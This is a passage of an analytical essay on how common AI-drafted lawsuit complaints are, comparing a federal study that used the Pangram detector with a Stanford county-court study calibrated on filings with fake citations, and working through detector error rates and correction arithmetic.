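Georgetown Law accepts that people use AI to write court filings. "Of course", it writes, because everyone uses it to write everything. But it objects to using Pangram to measure how often they do. Pangram is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how it works, and Shah and Levy support its accuracy with a single working paper that included no legal text. Georgetown also cites research from Dublin which found that a detector's benchmark score is a poor guide to its accuracy on other subject matter.

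Georgetown is right about the benchmark. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They also had four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a matching version of each passage. The novel excerpts were the longest type of human passage and averaged under 1,000 words.

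Pangram did best of the four detectors. Its error rates depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5–1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.6–3.8% |

Shah and Levy cite these results as a false positive rate of essentially zero and a miss rate of 0.5 to 3.8 percent. But their threshold, anything above zero, is looser than any in the table. Jabarian and Imas also calculated the best threshold for each type of writing, and for the two kinds of short review it was below 0.01. At those settings, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of Amazon reviews and 0.75 percent of restaurant reviews.

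The miss rates are harder to apply to complaints because AI wrote the whole of each passage in the main benchmark. Someone filing a lawsuit may write half the complaint, have a chatbot write the rest, and then revise both.

Georgetown's point that little research exists on Pangram has become weaker as other researchers have tested it:

- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave it 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent AI models, and it classified all 400 correctly.
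- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a period before AI text was common, and it flagged two.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged no fully human documents and caught 96.7 percent of fully AI-written ones.

These results make frequent false alarms unlikely in ordinary prose. They don't establish how much AI text Pangram misses in complaints, and it can perform much worse in specialized writing. In *SnapJudge*, it missed about two-thirds of the AI-written mathematical proofs. Pangram 4 and 4.1 are also newer than any version Shah and Levy could have used in March. Version 3.3, released in May, improved detection in texts of more than 2,000 words, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Many complaints are that long, so the version Shah and Levy used may have missed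 AI text that a later one would catch.

The choice of detector affects the count too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* tested a competing detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the articles labeled human but only 392 of those labeled AI. The federal study might therefore have reported a lower figure if it had used GPTZero, though the comparison doesn't show which detector was wrong.

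*The New Pro Se* uses three measures of wording that are public and easy to recompute, which partly answers the objection that nobody can inspect Pangram. Cohen-Sasson applied them to 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. He ranked each complaint on each measure and flagged it if its average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some human-written complaints score that high, so he counted only the increase over the level before ChatGPT.

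Among complaints not written on a court form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points at the study's chosen cutoff, 15.4 at a looser one and 10.3 at a stricter one. Among form complaints, it was 4.3 points. The share of complaints in the top quarter on all three features also rose, from 2.1 to 8.3 percent.

Cohen-Sasson also reports that the flagged share closely followed the number of ChatGPT users from quarter to quarter. This is weaker evidence, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily over the same few years will correlate. Still, a simple public method and a proprietary one both show AI-like text increasing in federal complaints after 2022. Cohen-Sasson's percentages can't confirm the 18 percent figure, because they cover only people without lawyers and end in September 2025.

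Georgetown's other objections concern particular kinds of writers and text. The research it cites on non-native English speakers is about AI detectors in general, but the concern also applies to Pangram, since version 3.3 produced fewer false positives on non-native writing than earlier versions did. Such errors could affect complaints by immigrants suing over delayed applications, for example.

Studies disagree on how well Pangram detects AI text that has been rewritten. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to sound human, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores on AI-written academic text largely disappeared after similar rewriting. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in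 a filing, which may give lawyers a reason to rework AI drafts. Any AI text that Pangram misses because of rewriting makes the 18 percent figure too low, so it doesn't weaken the finding that AI text is present.

### What the complaints from before 2023 can establish

Shah and Levy's best reply to Georgetown is the 800 complaints in their sample from 2019 to 2022. These are legal documents from the same archive as the rest of the sample, and Shah and Levy tested them with the same detector at the same threshold. Almost all predate ChatGPT, so they directly test how often Pangram flags a human-written federal complaint as AI, and it did so at most once.

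With one mistake in 800, Pangram's actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.7 percent. Even at that rate, it would wrongly flag only one or two of the 200 complaints from early 2026, and it flagged 36. Errors could explain all 36 only if the false positive rate had risen after 2022 to about 25 times that upper limit. Human legal writing may have changed a little since then if lawyers have picked up phrases from AI text, but hardly enough to explain such an increase.

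The check is weaker evidence of Pangram's accuracy on complaints by people without lawyers. RECAP holds few of these complaints, so the 800 include few, and even fewer by non-native English speakers. Pangram could misclassify such writers' complaints fairly often and still make no more than one error in this sample. Those errors would have little effect on the 18 percent figure, which rests mainly on lawyers' complaints, but a large effect on the results of anyone running the same test only on self-represented plaintiffs, or in a state court where they are more common.

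The old complaints also can't show how much AI text Pangram misses, because they contain essentially none. Measuring that would require complaints known to be AI-assisted, and Shah and Levy had none. Pangram could miss a lot, since Stanford HAI reports that existing detectors such as Pangram either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning.

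## The Stanford study of county court complaints

Unlike Shah and Levy, the Stanford team had nearly 1,000 court filings by people who had almost certainly used AI, since judges had caught them citing cases that don't exist. With these filings, the team could estimate how much AI text a detector misses in legal writing and how often it flags human writing as AI, then correct for both errors. After that correction, according to Stanford HAI, almost none of the Santa Clara County complaints examined from 2022 appeared to have been drafted with AI, but over a third of those from 2026 did.

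Shah and Levy's first recommendation had been that researchers repeat their study on state court data. Georgetown Law thought this recommendation made it especially important to point out the weaknesses of AI detectors. According to KQED, the Stanford researchers say their study is the first to measure AI use in state trial courts.

### Which complaints the study covers

The team collected complaints from four state courts, and its main figures are for the county courts of Santa Clara and San Francisco. Both counties are centers of the technology industry, so their residents and lawyers may have started using AI earlier than people elsewhere.

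Excluding debt-collection cases makes sense in a study of how people draft lawsuits, because creditors often file these cases in bulk from templates that barely change between defendants. A law firm that had a chatbot rewrite its 2019 template could add thousands of AI-assisted complaints to the count with that one decision, whereas reusing the old template would add none.

Debt cases also tend to depend more on the paperwork than on the writing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted default judgment, meaning the plaintiff won because the defendant never responded. In 10 percent of the cases, they found inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and in 4 percent, defects that should have prevented judgment.

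Leaving these cases out probably raises the percentage. If 400 of a court's 1,000 complaints were debt cases with no AI text, and 35 percent of the other 600 were AI-assisted, the share for the whole court would be 21 percent.

### Why one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent

AI detectors use stylistic habits, such as heavy use of em dashes, that vary with the kind of writing. A detector trained on essays and news articles may therefore rely on the wrong signs in a lawsuit, and boilerplate makes detection harder still.

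Many paragraphs in California complaints begin with some version of "Plaintiff is informed and believes, and thereon alleges". Lawyers have copied the phrase from one another for generations, and a chatbot trained on documents that contain it may well use it too. The phrase is therefore almost no evidence of who wrote the paragraph. A detector could flag a lawyer's work as AI because the phrase is predictable, or miss a chatbot's work because it resembles so much human writing.

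The Stanford team found that AI detection was especially poor in professional fields and that results could depend heavily on researchers' choices. Changing one detector's settings produced results ranging from 10 to 98 percent on the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints.

The most familiar setting is the threshold, the score above which a detector labels a text as AI-written. On ordinary prose, it can matter very little. When Jabarian and Imas raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of AI passages it missed rose by only a few percentage points, so it must have given nearly all of those passages a score above 0.9. If the threshold explains the spread in Santa Clara, the detector must have given most complaints scores in the middle, where a small change in the threshold can reclassify many documents.

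If 35 percent of those complaints were AI-assisted, roughly the study's final estimate, the detector would have been far wrong at both extremes. At the setting that flagged 10 percent of complaints, it would have caught at most 10 of every 35 AI-assisted ones. At the setting that flagged 98 percent, it would have wrongly flagged at least 63 of every 65 human-written ones.

Researchers who knew the error rates could in theory correct either result, but at the loosest setting the correction would depend too heavily on the exact false positive rate to be usable. With a sensitivity of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 97 percent, a flagged share of 98 percent implies a true share of 33 percent. With a false positive rate of 96 percent, it would imply a true share of 50 percent.

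### Fake citations as proof of AI use

Researchers need human and AI documents of the kind they plan to test to choose a sensible threshold for a detector. For each detector, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximized the gap between the share of AI passages it caught and the share of human passages it wrongly flagged. They could do this because they had generated the AI passages themselves.

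The Stanford researchers wanted real filings written with the help of AI, not complaints they had generated themselves with a chatbot. A researcher's prompt may look nothing like what a tenant or a busy lawyer would type, and real litigants add facts, paste in old text and revise. Hallucinated citations offered a way to find these filings. A lawyer might get a page number wrong by hand, but a convincing name for a case that never existed is much more likely to come from a language model.

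Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, set up the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025 to track cases in which judges accuse or admonish parties for using fictitious citations. A year later it held more than 1,200 cases from around the world, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Charlotin told OPB that he had recently recorded ten cases from ten different courts in one day. On September 7, 2026, ComplexDiscovery found 2,022 decisions in a public database of this kind, probably Charlotin's.

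A big advantage of using these cases for training and testing is that the evidence of AI use doesn't depend on writing style. A judge discovers a fake citation by looking it up. If the Stanford team had instead asked lawyers which filings sounded like ChatGPT, it would have tested whether detectors share lawyers' impressions of AI prose, and those impressions could be wrong.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* combined its own search with other tracking efforts and counted over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. The filings came from both lawyers and self-represented people, the two groups that the Stanford study compares.

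The Stanford team built a benchmark called PhantomDocket from a set of control documents and nearly 1,000 filings, a figure reported by Focal News, in which judges had flagged fake citations. Filings from before ChatGPT represent human writing in the comparison. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a 2026 test of tools that detect hallucinated citations, similarly limited its appeals-court briefs to those from 2012 to 2021 to reduce the risk that AI had written any of them.

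The study's main technical advance over the federal research is that it has both documents known to be written with AI and documents known to be written without it. Cohen-Sasson has no complaints known to be AI-assisted, so he can't convert the 13.9-point rise that *The New Pro Se* found among non-form complaints into a share of AI-assisted ones. He would have to divide the rise by the difference between his measure's sensitivity and its false positive rate. A difference of 70 points would give a share of about 20 percent, while a difference of 50 points would give about 28 percent.

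### How ScoreMix estimates a share

The team's second tool, ScoreMix, calibrates a detector's scores to estimate the share of new complaints that are more similar to filings with hallucinated citations than to filings from before ChatGPT. It treats the new complaints as a mixture of these two groups.

The following example uses invented numbers and sorts a detector's scores into three bands.

| Detector score | Filings from before ChatGPT | Filings with fake citations | New complaints |
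|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 52% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 26.5% |
| High | 5% | 60% | 21.5% |

The new complaints score higher than the old filings but lower than the ones with fake citations. If a share π of them resembles the fake-citation group and the rest resemble the old filings, then in each band

share of new complaints = (1 − π) × share of old filings + π × share of fake-citation filings

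An analyst can try different values of π and see which one fits.

| Detector score | Predicted if π is 20% | Predicted if π is 30% | Predicted if π is 40% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| Medium | 26% | 26.5% | 27% | 26.5% |
| High | 16% | 21.5% | 27% | 21.5% |

A share of 30 percent fits exactly. With real data no value fits perfectly, so a standard approach is to choose the π that makes the observed scores most probable. For complaints with scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, that means maximizing

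Σ log[(1 − π) × *h*(*sᵢ*) + π × *a*(*sᵢ*)]

where *h*(*s*) is how common a score is among the old filings and *a*(*s*) is how common it is among those with fake citations.

This approach greatly reduces the problem of choosing a threshold. In the invented example, counting only high scores as AI would flag 21.5 percent of the new complaints, and counting medium scores too would flag 48 percent. Correcting each result gives the same answer:

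- High scores only: (21.5 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) = 30 percent.
- Medium and high scores: (48 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 30 percent.

The method also doesn't need to decide which individual complaints are AI-assisted. Among 1,000 new complaints in the example, the two groups would divide like this:

| Detector score | All complaints | Resembling fake-citation filings | Share of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 520 | 30 | 6% |
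| Medium | 265 | 90 | 34% |
| High | 215 | 180 | 84% |

Medium scores are slightly more common in the fake-citation group (30 percent of filings) than among the old filings (25 percent). But human-written complaints are more common overall, so only about a third of medium-scoring complaints belong to the fake-citation group. Counting every complaint that looks more like the fake-citation group would include all the medium and high scores and give a figure of 48 percent. Even among high-scoring complaints, about one in six is human-written.

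*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a similar method from 2024, which estimates what fraction of a large body of text AI has substantially modified. Its developers estimated 6.5 to 16.9 percent for AI conference peer reviews written soon after ChatGPT's release. ScoreMix estimates a fraction of filings rather than of text.

The correction widens the margin of error because the two groups' scores overlap. If researchers knew which of 200 complaints were AI-assisted, chance alone would leave an estimate of 30 percent uncertain by about 6 points either way. In the invented example, where they have to infer the share from the number of high-scoring complaints, the margin would be about 10 points. The benchmark adds further uncertainty because it is based on a sample of nearly 1,000 fake-citation filings.

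### Whether careless filings can stand for careful ones

The people whom judges catch with fake citations are probably not typical AI users, because they didn't check whether the cases existed. Lawyers who check their citations stay out of Charlotin's database, even if a chatbot wrote most of their text. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used that database to look at which attorneys submit fake citations. She noted that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. Penalties can be large. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to OPB.

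People who don't check citations probably don't edit much either, so the fake-citation filings may contain longer stretches of raw chatbot prose than a careful lawyer's AI-assisted complaint. The Stanford team noticed that these filings were full of telltale signs of AI writing, including some the team hadn't known about.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can distinguish AI-edited text from both human writing and fully AI-generated text. Pangram gives an example of ChatGPT editing the same paragraph with different prompts. The version that ChatGPT had only cleaned up scored 0.52 for AI assistance, one with more vibrant language scored 0.79, and one in the style of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro scored 0.89.

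If careful AI use produces middling scores, a mixture of only two groups will undercount it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court receives 1,000 complaints:

| Type of complaint | Number | Share with high scores | Number with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Heavily AI-written | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Lightly AI-edited | 200 | 16% | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 18.2% | 182 |

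The calculation gives (18.2 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 24 percent, although people used AI on 40 percent of the complaints. Each lightly edited complaint counts as only a fifth of an AI-assisted one, which is probably the main reason that the Stanford researchers call their estimates "conservative". In this example, 24 percent is fairly close to the share of complaints that contain text much like a chatbot's, but far below the share on which people used AI at all.

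The undercount could grow as language models change. The researchers warn that detection will get harder "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style". The fake-citation filings in the benchmark accumulated over several years, and models that make up fewer cases will add fewer examples to it. Complaints from 2026 may therefore come from newer models that write less like the benchmark and more like a person.

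Other errors could make the estimate too high. A fake citation proves that AI had a part in the filing, but not that it wrote the prose. A lawyer could write a brief without AI, then ask a chatbot for supporting cases and paste them in. The benchmark would label that brief as AI-written, but the detector would score it like human work, so the detector would seem less sensitive than it is. ScoreMix would then correct for too many missed complaints.

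In the first invented example, suppose that one in six of the fake-citation filings was human prose with invented cases pasted in. The true share of complaints with AI prose would be 25 percent, and the calculation would still return 30. In general, if a fraction *d* of the fake-citation filings is really human writing,

estimated share = true share ÷ (1 − *d*)

This error could turn a true share of 20 percent into an estimate of 35 only if humans wrote the prose in more than four in ten of the fake-citation filings. That seems unlikely given how many signs of AI the researchers saw in them. Light editing, by contrast, is common. Thai and colleagues point out that a significant proportion of requests to language models are for edits to the user's own text. The undercount is therefore probably the larger of the two errors.

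Lawyers cite cases mainly in motions and briefs, where they argue the law, while a complaint mostly describes what happened, so the fake-citation filings probably include many briefs. A detector may score an AI-written brief differently from an AI-written complaint. If complaints contain more boilerplate, the AI-written ones may score lower than the benchmark suggests, which would again make the estimate too low.

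The controls have to match the new complaints too, because ScoreMix could count any other difference between the groups as AI use. People without lawyers write differently from lawyers, for example. Suppose that 15 percent of human-written complaints by self-represented people received high scores, while only 5 percent of the controls did. In the first invented example, the calculation would then give an AI-assisted share of 18 percent for these complaints even if none were AI-assisted. The estimate could also be too low, since a lawyer's prose may resemble a chatbot's more than an untrained writer's uneven prose does. The choice of controls therefore matters most for the study's figures on self-represented people.

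Researchers can test the calculation directly by setting aside some of PhantomDocket's filings, mixing the human and AI ones in known proportions and checking whether ScoreMix recovers those proportions. Success would show that the arithmetic works on filings like those in the benchmark, but not how well the method handles a complaint that a careful lawyer drafted with AI and then rewrote.

### The rise from 2022 to 2026

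All the study's main figures are estimates of the share of complaints with signs of AI-assisted drafting.

| Complaints | Year | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2022 | Near zero |
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2026 | More than a third |
| Santa Clara and San Francisco, excluding debt collection | 2026 | More than a third |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2024 | 19% |
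| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2026 | 72% |
| Santa Clara, filed by attorneys | 2026 | About a third |

The near-zero result for 2022 is partly a product of the method. Almost all complaints from that year predate ChatGPT, and ScoreMix measures how far complaints have moved away from filings of that period, so it should find little movement in 2022. The result is still reassuring, because a result of 10 percent would have indicated a problem with the controls.

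The increase after 2022 is stronger evidence because most possible errors would affect every year. If the detector wrongly flags a standard legal phrase as AI-written, it should do so in 2022 as well as in 2026. If AI did not cause the rise, human-written complaints would have had to become much more like the fake-citation filings within four years. Lawyers may have picked up a few writing habits from chatbots, and courts may have changed some forms, but neither seems likely to have affected a third of complaints.

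The largest change was among people without lawyers. Focal News reports that the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. Most of that increase would remain even if there were a serious error in the controls. If people had written all the self-represented complaints flagged in 2024, and the method wrongly flagged human-written complaints at the same rate in 2026, the corrected share for 2026 would be (72 − 19) ÷ (100 − 19), or about 65 percent.

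Chance is also unlikely to explain the rise, even if the groups were small. If each year had only 25 self-represented complaints, the 95 percent intervals for a simple count would run from about 8 to 38 percent in 2024 and from about 52 to 86 percent in 2026. The calibration would widen both intervals somewhat, but a small sample would cast more doubt on the exact figure of 72 percent than on the conclusion that the share rose steeply.

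The figure for attorneys, about a third, is more likely to be too low. Lawyers have professional reasons to check and rewrite a chatbot's draft, and the more they rewrite it, the less it resembles the careless filings in the benchmark. Self-represented people may edit less, so the method may catch more of their AI use. Part of the gap between 72 percent and a third could therefore reflect how much each group edits AI drafts, as well as how often it uses AI.

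## Whether the federal and Bay Area percentages can be compared

The two headline figures are hard to compare because the studies differ in nearly everything that could affect a percentage. Shah and Levy's 18 percent is the share of a national federal sample that was flagged as AI-drafted, while the Stanford study's "more than a third" is a calibrated estimate for part of the state court docket in two counties. On their own, the figures do not show that AI drafting is about twice as common in state courts as in federal ones, or confirm Shah and Levy's prediction of a larger effect in state courts.

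| | Federal study | Stanford study |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and region | Federal district courts nationwide | County courts of Santa Clara and San Francisco |
| Case types left out | Prisoners' cases | Debt collection |
| Who is in the sample | Plaintiffs with and without lawyers, but too few without | Plaintiffs with and without lawyers |
| Months of 2026 | January to 20 March at the latest | Possibly into the autumn (published 19 November) |
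| Detector | Pangram | Existing detectors, adjusted for court filings |
| Calibration | None, apart from a check for false positives on 800 older complaints | ScoreMix, using nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations and a set of controls |
| What counts as positive | Any probability above zero that AI generated the text | Closer resemblance to the fake-citation filings than to filings from before ChatGPT |
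| Result for 2026 | 18% | More than a third |

The difference in the second-to-last row should, if anything, have made the federal figure the higher of the two, so something else must explain the gap. Under Shah and Levy's rule, one AI-written passage could make a whole complaint count as a hit, whereas a lightly edited complaint adds only a fraction to ScoreMix's total.

### The mix of litigants

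The shortage of self-represented plaintiffs in RECAP may help explain the difference between the federal and Bay Area percentages. Focal News reported that 72 percent of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI, compared with about a third of attorney-filed ones. A sample made up mostly of lawyers' complaints should therefore give a lower figure.

To see how much lower, apply Santa Clara's two rates to the federal courts. People without lawyers took part in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, so the calculation is

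(0.168 × 72) + (0.832 × 33) ≈ 40 percent

This is more than double the share that Pangram flagged. The 16.8 percent isn't quite the right weight, because it includes cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer. Removing those cases would bring it down to about 15 percent. On the other hand, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff was rising fast, and *The New Pro Se* put it at 22.3 percent by the last quarter of that year. The choice hardly matters:

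| Share of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs | Expected share with signs of AI, at Santa Clara's rates |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 15% | 39% |
| 16.8% | 40% |
| 22.3% | 42% |

Santa Clara's rates for represented and self-represented plaintiffs are both well above the federal figure of 18 percent, so no mix of the two groups could produce that figure. At Santa Clara's rates, a sample with no self-represented plaintiffs would still come out at 33 percent.

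The two samples may not have differed much in their mix of complaints by lawyers and by self-represented plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs wrote about 5 percent of the complaints the Stanford team examined in Santa Clara if the overall figure there was 35 percent, and about 18 percent if it was 40 percent. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded, but they suggest that lawyers wrote most of the complaints in both samples.

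Lawyers' complaints must therefore account for much of the gap. If self-represented plaintiffs wrote 16.8 percent of the federal sample and Pangram flagged none of their complaints, the flagged share of lawyers' complaints would still be only about 22 percent. It would rise to about 29 percent if the overall flagged share were 23.9 percent, the top of the 95 percent interval, instead of 18 percent. Either federal lawyers used AI less than lawyers in Santa Clara did, or Pangram missed more of what they wrote with it.

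The AI certification rules in most federal district courts could lead lawyers who want to avoid questions to skip the chatbot or rewrite its draft. Shah and Levy say it is hard to tell how much such rules constrain anyone.

### AI text that Pangram missed

The formula for turning a flagged share into a true share is called the Rogan-Gladen correction. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Elazar and Antoniak applied it to Pangram's labels in a 2026 study of scientific preprints.

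Shah and Levy supplied two of the three numbers it needs. Pangram flagged 18 percent of the complaints from early 2026, and its one hit among 800 older complaints gives a false positive rate of 0.125 percent. If its sensitivity was 50 percent, the calculation is

(18 − 0.125) ÷ (50 − 0.125) ≈ 36 percent

AI-drafted text that the detector missed could therefore account for the whole gap between the federal and Bay Area percentages. The next table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities, treating "more than a third" as 35 percent. Its ranges cover only the sampling error in a sample of 200 complaints.

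| Pangram's sensitivity on federal complaints | Corrected federal share | Range | Bay Area share divided by federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 13–24% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 24% | 18–32% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 36% | 26–48% | 1.0 |
| 32% | 56% | 41–75% | 0.6 |

The last row uses the sensitivity that *SnapJudge* found for Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs. If AI-drafted complaints were as hard to detect as AI-written proofs, AI drafting would be more common in federal courts than in the Bay Area, but there is no particular reason to think they are. The false positive rate has much less effect. Raising it to 0.7 percent, about the highest value compatible with one hit in 800, lowers the 36 percent figure to 35 percent.

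Nobody has measured Pangram's sensitivity on federal complaints, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Pangram does very well on ordinary prose, and Shah and Levy used the lowest possible threshold, which should have increased sensitivity. But they did no tuning, and Stanford HAI found that detectors like Pangram did poorly on court filings without tuning.

A sensitivity of 50 percent would not require Pangram to be bad at recognizing raw chatbot prose. Imagine that it caught 95 percent of the complaints that people pasted straight from a chatbot, but only 20 percent of those that people wrote themselves and then had a chatbot polish. If the pasted ones made up 40 percent of all AI-assisted complaints, its overall sensitivity would be

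(0.4 × 95) + (0.6 × 20) = 50 percent

Lawyers probably produce many of the mixed documents that Georgetown Law warned about, because they tend to start from an old complaint rather than a blank page.

Researchers in other fields have also been unable to measure how much AI writing their detectors miss. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which labeled essays with the detector GPTZero and also considered Pangram, gives no false negative rate because nobody knows which applicants really used AI. Its researchers conclude that their results may describe *detectable* AI use rather than all AI use. They are fairly confident that they missed few essays written entirely by AI, since earlier tests found low miss rates on such text. That reasoning is less safe for a complaint full of boilerplate than for a personal essay.

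The Stanford trial, in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, also can't establish how the federal and Bay Area percentages compare. Even at the lowest possible threshold, Pangram flagged only 18 percent of the early-2026 federal complaints, so changing the threshold could not have brought that figure near 98 percent. The wide range in Santa Clara probably came from a detector other than Pangram, or from settings other than the threshold.

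The Bay Area figure has errors of its own, which change the sensitivity that Pangram would need for the two shares to match:

- ScoreMix undercounts lightly edited complaints. If it captured four-fifths of AI-assisted complaints, the real Bay Area share would be about 44 percent, and the federal share would equal it at a sensitivity of 41 percent.
- Some of the fake-citation filings may be human prose with invented cases pasted in. If one in six were, the real Bay Area share would be about 29 percent, and the federal share would equal it at a sensitivity of 61 percent.

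### Growth during 2026

During a period of fast growth, the few months between the two samples can make a visible difference.

In its most recent increase, the flagged share in the federal sample rose from 10.5 to 18 percent over about seven months, roughly one percentage point a month. If the Stanford complaints were spread evenly from January to September, they were on average about three months newer than the federal ones. Three more months at the same pace would have brought the federal share to 21 percent. If the share had instead kept growing by the same proportion each month, it would have reached a little under 23 percent.

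That closes about a quarter of the gap. At a steady pace, the federal share wouldn't reach 35 percent until mid-2027. With proportional growth, it would have reached that level around November 2026, but only the newest complaints in the Stanford sample could have been that recent. Both projections rest on two samples of 200, so the true pace could have been much slower or faster.

The timing of the sample matters more for self-represented plaintiffs. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose by 53 points between 2024 and 2026, or about two points a month. If the sample had ended in March, the figure would probably have been noticeably below 72 percent.

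### Whether the Bay Area is unusual

The best geographic evidence from federal complaints weighs against another possible explanation for the gap, early adoption of AI in the Bay Area. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson compared the federal circuits, which are regional groups of courts, by the share of self-represented complaints that his measure of wording flagged. He left out complaints written on court forms.

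| Federal circuit | Flagged share, self-represented non-form complaints |
|---|---|
| Tenth | 33.3% |
| Fourth | 30.0% |
| First | 29.3% |
| District of Columbia | 29.1% |
| Eleventh | 24.7% |
| Sixth | 15.5% |
| Ninth (includes California) | 14.9% |

The Ninth Circuit's figure is less than half the Tenth's and closer to the national figure, which was about 17.5 percent among cases that had ended.

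This is only weak evidence about Santa Clara. The Ninth Circuit covers nine states, including Montana and Arizona, so its average could hide higher AI use in one area. Cohen-Sasson's figures also cover only civil rights and "other statutory" cases, and they include human-written complaints that score high. If such complaints were more common in some circuits before ChatGPT, part of the regional difference is unrelated to AI. The comparison also excludes lawyers, who seem to have written most of the complaints in both headline samples.

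Still, a regional explanation for the gap requires AI drafting to be twice as common in two Bay Area counties as it is nationally. Nothing in the federal data supports a difference that large.

### Debt collection and other bulk filings

Unlike the federal sample, the county figure excludes debt collection cases. Excluding them raises the county percentage if collectors reuse old templates, but could lower it if they draft with AI. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that both self-represented litigants and frequent filers such as debt collection agencies could be using generative AI to write complaints.

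The court-wide share depends heavily on how often debt collectors use AI. If debt cases made up 40 percent of a court's complaints and 35 percent of the other complaints were drafted with AI, the share for the whole court would be 21 percent if collectors never used AI and 53 percent if they used it for four in five of their complaints. The first figure is close to the federal 18 percent, and the second is about three times the federal share.

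Federal courts also have bulk filings. Shah and Levy removed mass litigation from their filing counts but describe no such filter for the text sample. Suits over the same product may share a template, and any in the sample could have lowered the flagged share, as debt cases might in Santa Clara. There were probably few, because Shah and Levy picked a random day before picking a case, which keeps a burst of filings on a few days from dominating the sample.

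### A closer match, and how little it takes to close the gap

Comparing the same kind of plaintiff at about the same time removes two of the differences. *The New Pro Se* found a 13.9-point rise among non-form federal complaints. Comparing that rise with Santa Clara's 72 percent would suggest that self-represented people use AI five times as often in the county court.

Cohen-Sasson's figure of 13.9 points is an average for the period from ChatGPT's release to September 2025, which has its midpoint in spring 2024. Comparing it with the 2024 Santa Clara estimate for self-represented complaints, 19 percent, lowers the ratio from 5 to about 1.4. The remaining difference could be a measurement artifact, because Cohen-Sasson's measure misses some AI text, and correcting for that could raise the figure to 19 or more.

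The comparison is imperfect because an average over a period of steep growth isn't the same as the value at its midpoint, and the federal complaints come from only two categories of case. Even so, a large ratio between the two percentages can shrink sharply once the dates are matched.

The gap between the headline figures could also nearly close without any extreme assumption. Three months of growth would raise the federal share from 18 to about 22 percent. If Pangram missed a quarter of AI-assisted complaints, correcting for that would raise the share further, to 29 percent. If debt cases made up 15 percent of the county docket and contained no AI text, including them would lower the Bay Area share from 35 to 30 percent.

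Other reasonable assumptions widen the gap. If Pangram detected 95 percent of AI-assisted federal complaints and ScoreMix captured 80 percent of those in the Bay Area, the shares would be 19 percent in federal courts and 44 percent in the Bay Area, a ratio of 2.3.

### The trend survives and the ratio does not

Both studies found almost no AI text in complaints from before ChatGPT and a steep rise afterward. That comparison is valid because an error that stays constant from year to year changes the height of a curve but not its basic shape. If Pangram detected half of all AI-assisted complaints every year, the corrected federal shares from 2023 to early 2026 would be 2, 7, 21 and 36 percent, about twice the flagged share in each period.

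A change in Pangram's sensitivity could alone explain the entire rise in the federal share only if Pangram were about 18 times as likely to catch an AI-assisted complaint in early 2026 as in 2023. Its sensitivity may well have fallen over that period, because newer language models write more like people. However, the rise could partly reflect longer stretches of AI text within each complaint, which are easier to detect, as well as more complaints containing AI text.

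The studies used different courts and methods, so they are unlikely to share a mistake. Their agreement on the direction and rough speed of change is better evidence than either result alone.

The two percentages don't show that AI drafting is twice as common in state courts. Shah and Levy think their figure of 18 percent is probably a lower bound, and the Stanford researchers call their figure of a third conservative. If both are minimums, either true share could be the larger. State courts may well see more AI drafting, as Shah and Levy expected, but the ratio of the two percentages is not evidence of it.

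### A test that would settle it

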